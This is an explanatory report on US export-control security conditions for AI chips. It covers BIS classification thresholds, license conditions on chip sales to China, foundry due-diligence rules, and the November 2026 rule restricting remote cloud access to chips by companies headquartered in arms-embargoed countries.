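# Security conditions on exports of AI technology across the supply chain

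## Export licenses, security conditions and the four layers of the AI supply chain

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, who may receive them and on what terms. States have long used them for weapons and for civilian products with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them for the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these controls block a sale, while others allow it if the exporter or the recipient accepts a security condition, which is a duty such as screening customers, guarding a data center or reporting where the chips are.

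Most of the law is American, because US rules apply to most advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Under Executive Order 14434, US official texts now use "Super Intelligence (SI)" for AI, so the "advanced SI semiconductors" in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) are AI chips.

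### What each layer sells and what it can see

Requiring a company to check its customers achieves little if the company never learns who they are. The AI supply chain has four layers, and what a company can learn about customers differs at each one.

Chip designers and foundries are the first layer. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell processors to server makers, distributors and cloud companies. Foundries, the largest of which is Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture the chips for the designers, and packaging firms then join the finished silicon to its memory. A designer knows the model, quantity and delivery address, but may know nothing about the final user if a distributor placed the order. A foundry works from the design file, so it can tell what sort of chip it is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* gives foundries two ways to estimate a chip's transistor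 count. They can multiply the density of the manufacturing process by the chip's area, or run standard design software on the file. A foundry should be suspicious if the chip has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that feeds the processor quickly), and the customer is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added further checks for foundries and packagers. Neither the designer nor the foundry ordinarily sees what a chip computes once it is in someone else's server.

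Cloud providers and data center operators sell computing time to model developers, ordinary businesses, governments and sometimes smaller cloud firms that resell it. An operator bills for processors by the hour, so it knows how much computing each account uses. It knows less about who is behind the account, especially when a reseller is involved. BIS guidance issued in May 2025 told chip exporters to be wary of any cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The guidance also asked for extra scrutiny of data centers with 10 megawatts or more of capacity for advanced chips. Morgan Lewis writes that data centers "are not the police" and that many of the judgments they must make about customers will turn out wrong.

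A model developer sells the use of a trained model, usually through a chat service or a programming interface. If it keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) private, every request passes through its own systems, so it can study what customers ask for, though it has a harder time telling who they are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in September 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a state-sponsored group using its coding agent to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organizations. But when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to get licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones and switched the models off for everybody. A developer that publishes its weights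 cannot monitor use in this way, because anyone can download the files and run them elsewhere.

Application firms build products on top of models, such as coding assistants, tools that sort medical records and customer service agents. They sell subscriptions to businesses and consumers, and they often know the customer's trade, the task and the documents involved. The model developer may see only requests from the application firm's single account.

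Export rules therefore bind chip makers most firmly, although chip makers see the least of how customers use AI. Shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export, but computing time is a service. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software on a US server that foreigners use without downloading it or receiving code, a license key or controlled technology. Much of what model developers and application firms sell fits that description, so the companies that can best see how customers use AI have mostly sold things that BIS did not count as exports. The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips reduces this mismatch by requiring chip exporters to look into the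 customers of the data centers they supply.

### How a license decision works

An exporter first determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that covers everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods containing more than a set share of controlled US parts, normally 25 percent of their value and 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. The foreign direct product rules, of which Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen, extend the EAR to certain items that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. Under these rules, a chip that never enters the United States can still need a US license. Published software and information mostly fall outside the EAR, which matters for open-weight models.

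BIS lists five facts that determine whether a transaction subject to the EAR requires a license: the item, the destination, the recipient, the use and any related conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons program. Several of the harder cases depend on what the seller knew.

The item comes first because its classification determines most of what follows. Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP, for which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the formula:

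TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length

MAC TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second (MAC TOPS) is half of it, about 494.5. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts, excluding any speed gained by skipping zeros in the data.

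A chip falls under the main entry, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the entry if its TPP divided by its die area in square millimeters is at least 5.92.

The original test of October 2022 was easier to design around because it covered only chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of its controlled chips with slower connections, and sold them in China until *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tightened the test. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, TPP also leaves out the size and speed of a chip's memory, which matter a great deal for AI. BIS has since limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP in its January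 2026 rule on chip sales to China. The November 2026 rule adds up TPP across a whole data center and sets a threshold of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

The exporter next checks the destination by looking up the item's reason for control on a chart of countries, where a mark in the cell means that the shipment needs a license. For AI chips, the most important group is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The AI chip rules usually add Macau. The user can also trigger a license requirement. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that need a license even for goods anyone else could buy freely, and it issues denial orders that cut named persons off from US exports. Some end uses, such as missiles or military intelligence, can trigger a requirement for any item.

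Some of these rules apply whatever the exporter believed, so shipping a controlled chip to China without a license breaks the law even if the exporter didn't know it. Many of the end-use rules apply only with "knowledge", which BIS defines broadly to include an awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge from warning signs that a seller ignored. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty on this basis, the first of its kind.

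In practice, how far a seller must investigate a customer depends on whether the sale raises red flags. BIS's examples include a customer who declines routine installation, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, the seller may take the customer's word. Otherwise the seller must inquire and, if the answers do not explain the red flag, should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. Telling sales staff not to ask questions is no defense, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. This standard is workable for a firm that meets its customers, but it requires much less of a firm that sells at a distance and learns little about them, because red flags can arise only from information that reaches the seller.

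### The vocabulary of movement and permission

"Export" has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech, and several related terms are also important in AI policy.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States, physically or electronically | A server maker ships H100s from California to Norway. |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Norwegian buyer sends the H100s on to Kazakhstan. |
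| In-country transfer | A change of user or use within one foreign country | The Norwegian buyer sells them to another firm in Oslo. |
| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States | An engineer in Texas shows controlled design files to a Chinese citizen on a work visa. |
| End-use control | A license requirement that depends on what the item will do | A seller of ordinary servers learns that a Chinese missile program will run on them, and now needs a license. |
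| Headquarters test | A rule that follows the home of the company or its ultimate parent, wherever the item is | AI chips for the Dubai office of a Beijing company need a license. |
| License exception | A standing permission that replaces an individual license if the exporter meets all its terms | A supplier sends a qualifying software update under the exception called TSU. |
| Validated end user | A recipient that BIS approves in advance for repeated shipments | An approved data center receives several batches of listed chips without a license for each. |
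| Is-informed letter | A letter in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports | BIS writes to a chip maker about one named chip and one country. |

Two of these have taken on new uses with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened validated end user status to data centers in specified countries, giving them a quicker route to chips than several separate licenses. The headquarters test addresses the problem that a Chinese company can own or rent a data center anywhere, which a control based only on location would miss. Older export law could mostly ignore this problem.

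### Bans, license requirements and conditions

A ban leaves exporters no ordinary way to get permission. The closest equivalent in the EAR is a denial order. No license exception overrides it, and BIS rarely grants the specific authorization that would. News coverage often calls every chip control a ban, which obscures the options BIS has between a ban and unrestricted export.

A license requirement forbids an export unless BIS approves it, and the exporter's chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts by assuming it will refuse the application, so the requirement works much like a ban. Under "case-by-case review", the application has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore change a market a great deal by changing the review policy and leaving the requirement in place, as it did for certain chips for China in January 2026.

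A security condition is part of an approved export license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Issuance of licenses*, a license covers the items, uses and parties in the application unless a condition narrows it, and the applicant must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. Breaking a condition is itself a violation of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A condition should also add a requirement that the EAR doesn't already impose. *Standard License Condition FAQs* explains that BIS stopped routinely writing "no reexport without prior authorization" into licenses in 2014 because the EAR already prohibited it.

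Some conditions are set outside the license. An applicant may have to certify facts before BIS will consider the case on its merits. Exemptions can also carry conditions. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for AI chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts shipments to US-headquartered companies if the exporter files reports.

### Five kinds of condition

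Nearly all security conditions for AI govern one of five things: who may use the item, where it may be, what it may be used for, how its holder must protect it, and what the parties must report. The conditions differ in who must meet them and how strict they are.

Export rules placed conditions on users before they covered AI. A foreign company that holds controlled US technology may in some cases share it with employees from third countries if it screens them for substantive ties to arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a salary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies the same idea to chips by requiring Chinese buyers of eligible chips to screen remote users.

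Export rules often set conditions on both where technology is kept and how it is protected. Under the EAR, sending unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if the sender both encrypts it from end to end to a US government standard and does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. For hardware, protection means locks, guards and access controls at the building, and the January 2026 rule requires applicants to describe the buyer's physical security.

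Purpose is the hardest of the five to establish, because the same chip can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory on the same day. Usually, the exporter certifies that the sale breaches no military end-use rule, or the license names a permitted use. Reporting conditions are less demanding. The exporter tells BIS how many chips it has shipped, or passes on a laboratory's test results, and keeps its records for five years. Reports do not themselves stop diversion, but BIS can compare them with what it finds later.

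The January rule also contains terms that fit none of the five. For any given chip, an exporter's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to American customers, and the exports must not delay American orders. These terms protect US supply, so an export could fail them even if the buyer's security were perfect.

The duties suit some layers better than others. A chip seller can confirm the delivery address on the day of delivery but can confirm very little afterwards. A cloud provider is better placed to limit who uses the chips, and a model developer or application firm is better placed to notice what they are used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to regulate the model layer directly in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide chip licensing and controlled certain closed model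 weights. BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the classification for weights has been removed from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### Chronology, October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 2022:** BIS introduces its first controls on AI chips for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip test, catching the A800 and H800.
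- **October 2024:** BIS opens validated end user status to data centers abroad.
- **December 2024:** The Bureau of Industry and Security adds controls on high-bandwidth memory.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and new due diligence procedures for foundries and packagers.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves certain chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
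- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department requires licenses for foreign access to two Anthropic models.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote use of chips by companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

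## Conditions on sales of AI chips

The rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 allows case-by-case review of some applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. To qualify, the applicant must certify a list of facts about the chip, the American market and the buyer, or commit to certifying them before shipment. Otherwise, BIS still reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

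### Which chips and buyers qualify

A qualifying chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, qualifies so narrowly that BIS seems to have set the limits to include it. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds both limits. BIS counts memory both inside the chip's package and mounted beside it, so moving memory between the two does not lower the total bandwidth. The rule's summary also confines the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, though the regulatory text does not repeat that restriction.

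The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments from third countries and sales to a Chinese company's overseas offices still face presumed denial. A Beijing firm therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, BIS reminded exporters that sales to such overseas offices have needed a license since November 2023. This arrangement makes more sense as a way to push Chinese purchases through one declared channel, where American officials can count and test the chips, than as a way to keep chips out of China.

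### What the applicant must show

Two of the certifications protect American buyers. The applicant must show, with data, that the exports will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that making chips for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for American users. A seller can document its orders, but the claim about foundry capacity is much harder to prove because it depends on what the foundry would have made instead.

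The volume cap, which limits exports of each chip to 50 percent of what American customers have received, is easier to check. BIS counts in TPP, but every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, so in practice this is a count of units. If American customers have received 600,000 of a chip, up to 300,000 can go to China. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application, so a chip with a long sales record starts with a large allowance. A chip made only for the Chinese market, as the A800 and H800 were, would have no allowance under this policy. But the cap does not limit the total computing power that China can buy, because each chip has its own allowance.

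Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform no better than described in the export application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample, but the laboratory, not the exporter, must choose it. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and its clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. Testing would catch an exporter who shipped a faster chip under the H200's name, but it does not restrict who uses the chip afterwards.

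The rule relies on the buyer to screen its customers and secure its site. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no barred party will get remote access to them. It must also obtain a description of the buyer's customer checks and send it to BIS with a description of the site's physical security. BIS set no minimum standard for either, so an applicant can meet both requirements by accurately describing weak checks and weak security. BIS would then have to catch the weakness in its review and refuse the license or add a condition.

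If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the applicant must also list the intended remote users that are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. This list might be short for an American cloud company's branch in China, but for a Chinese cloud company it would include nearly every customer and would go out of date as soon as new ones signed up. The applicant must also verify that such a buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop the buyer from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on the chips, since anyone could then download them. A hardware seller would find this condition hard to verify because it cannot see what the buyer trains.

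BIS committed to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of these certifications, by whatever methods it chose. It expected about 100 more license applications a year and estimated that the added paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or roughly 17 minutes per application, which is not enough time for a serious study of foundry capacity. US law generally keeps the details of license applications confidential, so the public learns of an approval mainly when a company or an official announces it.

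### The 25 percent charge

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The fee is the best-known term of the new policy, but the rule that followed doesn't include it. The government imposes the charge through import law instead. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds rose at the same time as the rule was issued. The president imposed that tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him restrict imports on national security grounds.

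The US can charge an import tariff on chips bound for China because foundries in Taiwan make most of them and the testing condition requires them to enter US customs territory before they go on to China. Whether the tariff is a tax on imports or exports matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Someone could still argue that a duty on goods passing through on their way to China is in substance an export tax. Exporters also need a license from BIS, which can refuse an applicant who is willing to pay the tariff.

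### Foundries and the presumption of control

All of these certifications depend on the seller knowing what the chip is, but a foundry that manufactures someone else's design may not know. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that chips TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies (the individual pieces of silicon inside finished chips) through Sophgo.

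The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 was a response to that discovery. The older warning sign of 50 billion transistors was too high, since chips with fewer transistors could still meet the definition of a controlled AI chip (BIS, 2025). A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product. For example, two dies of 40 billion transistors each would pass the foundry's check and leave the packaging plant as a chip with 80 billion. Some contracts also barred foundries from analyzing the design files that might have revealed what a customer was making.

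BIS therefore reversed the starting assumption. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful AI chips, and is for data centers. The presumption covers logic chips made on 16- or 14-nanometer manufacturing processes or finer. BIS based it on the manufacturing process because a foundry always knows which process it is using, whatever the customer claims about the chip's speed.

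A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in several ways, two of which depend on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and the foundry may accept their own classification of a chip. Companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain U.S.-allied countries can count as "authorized" designers without being on the list if they have no Chinese parent and agree to more reporting. For these companies, the foundry fills in a vetting form and reports to BIS each quarter which chips it sold them and how many. The form includes questions such as whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying, and any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag.

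The other way for a foundry to ship without a license was to verify that the finished chip stayed under a limit, normally 30 billion transistors, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. One of 24 approved packaging companies could also do this verification. Small designers without approved status relied on this option, as did Chinese designers of ordinary phone and car chips.

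For much of 2025 and 2026, companies could not be sure that the government meant to enforce these rules. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not, but that announcement was about the AI Diffusion Rule, and in the letter the article quotes, Moolenaar complains only of "ambiguity". BIS was still administering the foundry rule in April 2026, when its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) let designers keep authorized status until December 31, 2026, without applying for a place on the approved list. After that date, only applicants have the status, and they lose it 180 days after applying.

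The November 2026 rule closed the transistor-counting option to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, China and other countries that already faced licensing for AI chips, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to 이, the rule aims to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into parts that each pass the count. Genuine Singaporean designers can still apply for the approved list, but Chinese designers cannot, because BIS considers them too exposed to pressure to misreport their chips. Their foundries therefore now need a license.

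TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that the company would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers obtained US licenses, leaving Chinese designers mostly with older 28- and 40-nanometer processes. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, adds that the change threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A foundry can apply a test based on the manufacturing process with certainty, but the test also covers many chips that nobody would use to train an AI model and that the transistor count previously exempted.

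### Licenses for five more countries

Exports of finished AI chips to the same five countries now require a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there lawfully are more likely than usual to reach users the United States has not approved. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also restored earlier license requirements for other countries that the United States considers a security or missile-technology concern.

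The exemption for US-headquartered companies, which depends on the exporter's reports, also covers companies with a US ultimate parent. An American cloud company can thus equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one, even if it screens its customers more carefully. The exemption appeals to BIS because an exporter can usually establish where a company has its headquarters, but not who its future customers will be. However, American ownership does not rule out risky customers. Partly for that reason, BIS imposed a separate control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This control also applies to American-owned sites.

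The exemption depends on the final recipient or user of the chips, so an American reseller still needs a license to send them to a Malaysian buyer.

### Red flags and a doubtful reseller

For sales to countries where AI chips don't need a license, the seller's main guide is the set of warning signs that BIS issued in May 2025. BIS told exporters to check whether a customer's ultimate parent is in China and when the customer was founded, because many of the intermediaries in diversion schemes appeared after the first chip controls of October 2022. Besides considering the 10-megawatt threshold and where a cloud provider's users are headquartered, the seller should check that a data center has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips it orders.

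Suppose a company registered in Dublin in 2024 orders 2,000 H200s. It supplies incorporation papers, bank references and a signed statement that no Chinese company will use the chips. It describes itself as a reseller, and its papers mention no data center. Ireland is not one of the countries to which AI chip exports need a license, so the seller decides whether to fill the order.

The order would draw about 3 megawatts, including servers and cooling, well under the 10-megawatt threshold for extra scrutiny. But its total TPP is nearly 32 million, more than twice the 12 million at which the November rule starts to restrict computing power for Chinese companies, so a seller that checked only power consumption would miss this.

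Resellers do not usually own data centers, so the lack of one proves nothing by itself. The problem is that nobody has named the site where the chips will run or the company that will run them. The reseller's papers do not help, because they all come from the reseller and describe only the reseller. The seller should ask for the final customer and the site, then contact the site's operator directly to confirm that it has agreed to host the machines and has enough power for them. Resellers often keep their customer lists secret because they fear the manufacturer will sell to those customers directly. That is a fair worry, and a confidentiality agreement can address it.

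If the reseller wants the chips for stock and has no customer yet, the seller should refuse, or at least wait until there is one. Distributors of ordinary electronics routinely buy for stock, but with AI chips, such a sale means the seller cannot answer the questions that BIS expects it to ask. If the chips later surface in China, BIS could argue that the seller ignored an obvious warning. If the reseller had registered in Kuala Lumpur instead, the November rule would have required a license unless the final user was American, and BIS could itself have asked where the chips were going.

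### Seeing past the first buyer

Chip companies object that these conditions require too much of them. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to a customer Nvidia doesn't know. Each company has a contract only with the next one. A chip maker has no power to search a data center abroad or demand its customer records. The Sophgo case partly supports the objection, since TSMC dealt directly with the designer and still made Huawei's chips.

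The objection is right about what sellers can see today, but sellers can partly change that. The maker of a scarce product can refuse to sell through distributors that will not name their customers, and can require by contract that every reseller down the chain name theirs. Banks similarly had to find out who was behind shell companies. BIS can also choose tests that sellers can perform, as it did when it stopped relying on customers' claims about speed and asked foundries to look at the manufacturing process instead.

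Contract conditions work best up to delivery. A seller can require a named user and a real building, which would stop a careless diversion scheme or one run through an empty office. This would do much less against an established data center that passes every check and resells the chips six months later, because a contract lets the seller bring a claim for breach but doesn't help the seller detect one. Catching that kind of diversion takes inspections or a way to check where the chips are after the sale.

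## Remote use of chips through cloud providers

Until November 2026, a company that could not lawfully buy an advanced AI chip could usually rent access to one through a cloud provider. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that the license requirement for sales to Chinese companies already covered their overseas offices. But a British or Singaporean firm that kept its chips outside China could let a Chinese customer use them over the internet without a license.

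ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gained remote access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, as Morales reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026). The chips were in the Norwegian data center of Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale's formal customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. In a larger deal that became public in October 2026, the Chinese company Tencent is renting 100,000 AI chips from Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia for five years, according to Downing (2026) in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. The $7 billion price works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour.

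ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the computing power that China gets remotely in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. For a company that trains models, renting is nearly as good as owning, because it can send in data and code and download the finished model. The main drawback is that the provider can cut off the company's access.

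### Why BIS did not treat rental as an export

Companies can ask BIS how the EAR applies to something they plan to do, and BIS publishes some of its answers as advisory opinions. Two of these opinions, from 2009 and 2014, placed grid and cloud computing outside the EAR, according to Wiley Rein.

The reasoning is that the EAR regulates items, not services. Someone who rents a server sends in instructions and gets back results. The server stays where it is and the customer learns nothing about how to build one, so the provider has not transferred a controlled item. A customer who sends controlled data across a border may be exporting that data, but the provider is not exporting the computer.

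This is a fair reading of the word "export", but it fits some goods better than others. A foreign army has to possess a missile part to use it, whereas someone can use a computer's calculations from another continent. Governments had controlled powerful computers for decades because of what weapons laboratories might calculate on them, so the opinions left a gap from the start. The gap was small while few customers could rent anything close to a supercomputer, but AI made it large.

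Despite the opinions, other parts of the EAR restrict support for weapons programs and military intelligence, and BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to train AI models for such users could require a license. In the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, BIS asked for a list of the buyer's remote users. But these restrictions did not cover a video company in Beijing that wanted to train a commercial model in Norway.

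### What § 744.24 requires

BIS (2026) said in a press release that the November rule brings the protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule's main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip to get a license if they know it will be used in a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

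The section covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, products that contain such chips but are classified differently because of their encryption, and the associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The section applies to data centers in any foreign country, including close US allies.

The seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction, and, as elsewhere in the EAR, it cannot avoid that duty by declining to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters, foundries and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Data centers that serve such companies must also identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

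A chip seller will therefore have to ask a data center operator who its large tenants are, who owns them and how much computing capacity they rent. Detecting false answers is a separate and harder problem. The seller has probably done enough if the answers are plausible and nothing contradicts them, even if the operator lied.

The threshold for "significant" computing power is more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, counting power supplied both directly and through intermediaries. It is less clear whether a provider must add its Chinese customers together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in explaining the rule, refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each customer had its own allowance, a data center could serve ten Chinese tenants at 11 million TPP each without a license. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, so it would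 be safer for a provider to add them together until BIS says otherwise. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the aggregation method. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

**Linked data centers.** BIS counts data centers together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this rule, a provider could stay under the threshold by putting 700 H100s in each of several buildings. Cloud companies commonly link their sites this way because customers want a service that survives a power failure in one city. Having the same owner does not appear to be enough to link two sites.

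The headquarters test depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent is based. Spring would fall within it because ByteDance, its parent, has its headquarters in Beijing, even though Spring is registered in Singapore and the chips are in Norway. The Shanghai office of an American manufacturer falls outside the test because its parent is in the United States. The test is harder to apply to part-ownership. A Chinese fund with 30 percent of a Canadian start-up is not ordinarily its parent, but BIS expects exporters to find out about such stakes, and a seller who learns of one has to judge whether the fund actually controls the start-up.

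**Changes after delivery.** A data center with no Chinese customers when its chips arrive might have many a year later. If it starts to supply more than the threshold to covered companies, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the requirement applies even if the chips never move.

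Companies cannot rely here on the usual de minimis exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled US parts. A US chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server or larger system, as long as someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. AI chips account for so much of a server's price that few servers would have qualified anyway. Removing the exemption matters more for large installations, where a seller could have counted networking, storage and cooling equipment to lower the US share.

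**Review.** BIS will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, whereas a sale to a Chinese company's overseas office still faces one. Chinese companies will therefore find it easier to get approval to rent chips than to buy them. This difference makes some sense, because BIS can attach conditions to a data center's license, such as a limit on each tenant's share, and a provider can end a rental if the tenant misbehaves, but nobody can cut off a tenant's access to chips it owns.

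Case-by-case review also gives a great deal of discretion to officials who do not agree among themselves. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and sends them to other agencies for comment, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the wording showed that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". If he is right, the department that resisted the rule will now process the licenses, and providers have little basis for predicting what it will approve.

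The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. New arrangements get no such period, so a provider that took on a large Chinese tenant on November 20 needed a license first. A separate 30-day allowance covers some shipments that were already on their way.

### The threshold in chips

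An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so at most 758 of them, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers, fit under the 12 million threshold. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so at most 333 fit. As chips get faster, a Chinese company will be able to rent fewer of them without a license, although the total computing power it can rent this way will stay the same.

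That amount is small by the standards of the leading laboratories but still useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model that became well known in late 2024, on H800s, which match the H100 in TPP. A company with 758 such chips could do the same work in about five months. Under the threshold, a Chinese developer could therefore still train a respectable model on rented chips, but could not rent enough in a single place to keep up with the leading laboratories.

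The deals that prompted the rule are far above its threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s have a combined total processing performance of 72 million, six times the threshold. Oracle and Tencent have not said which chips Tencent is renting, but 100,000 H100s would exceed 130 times the threshold. Because Oracle is headquartered in the United States, it is exempt from the new license requirement for Malaysia and its neighbors if the reports are filed, but it is not exempt from § 744.24.

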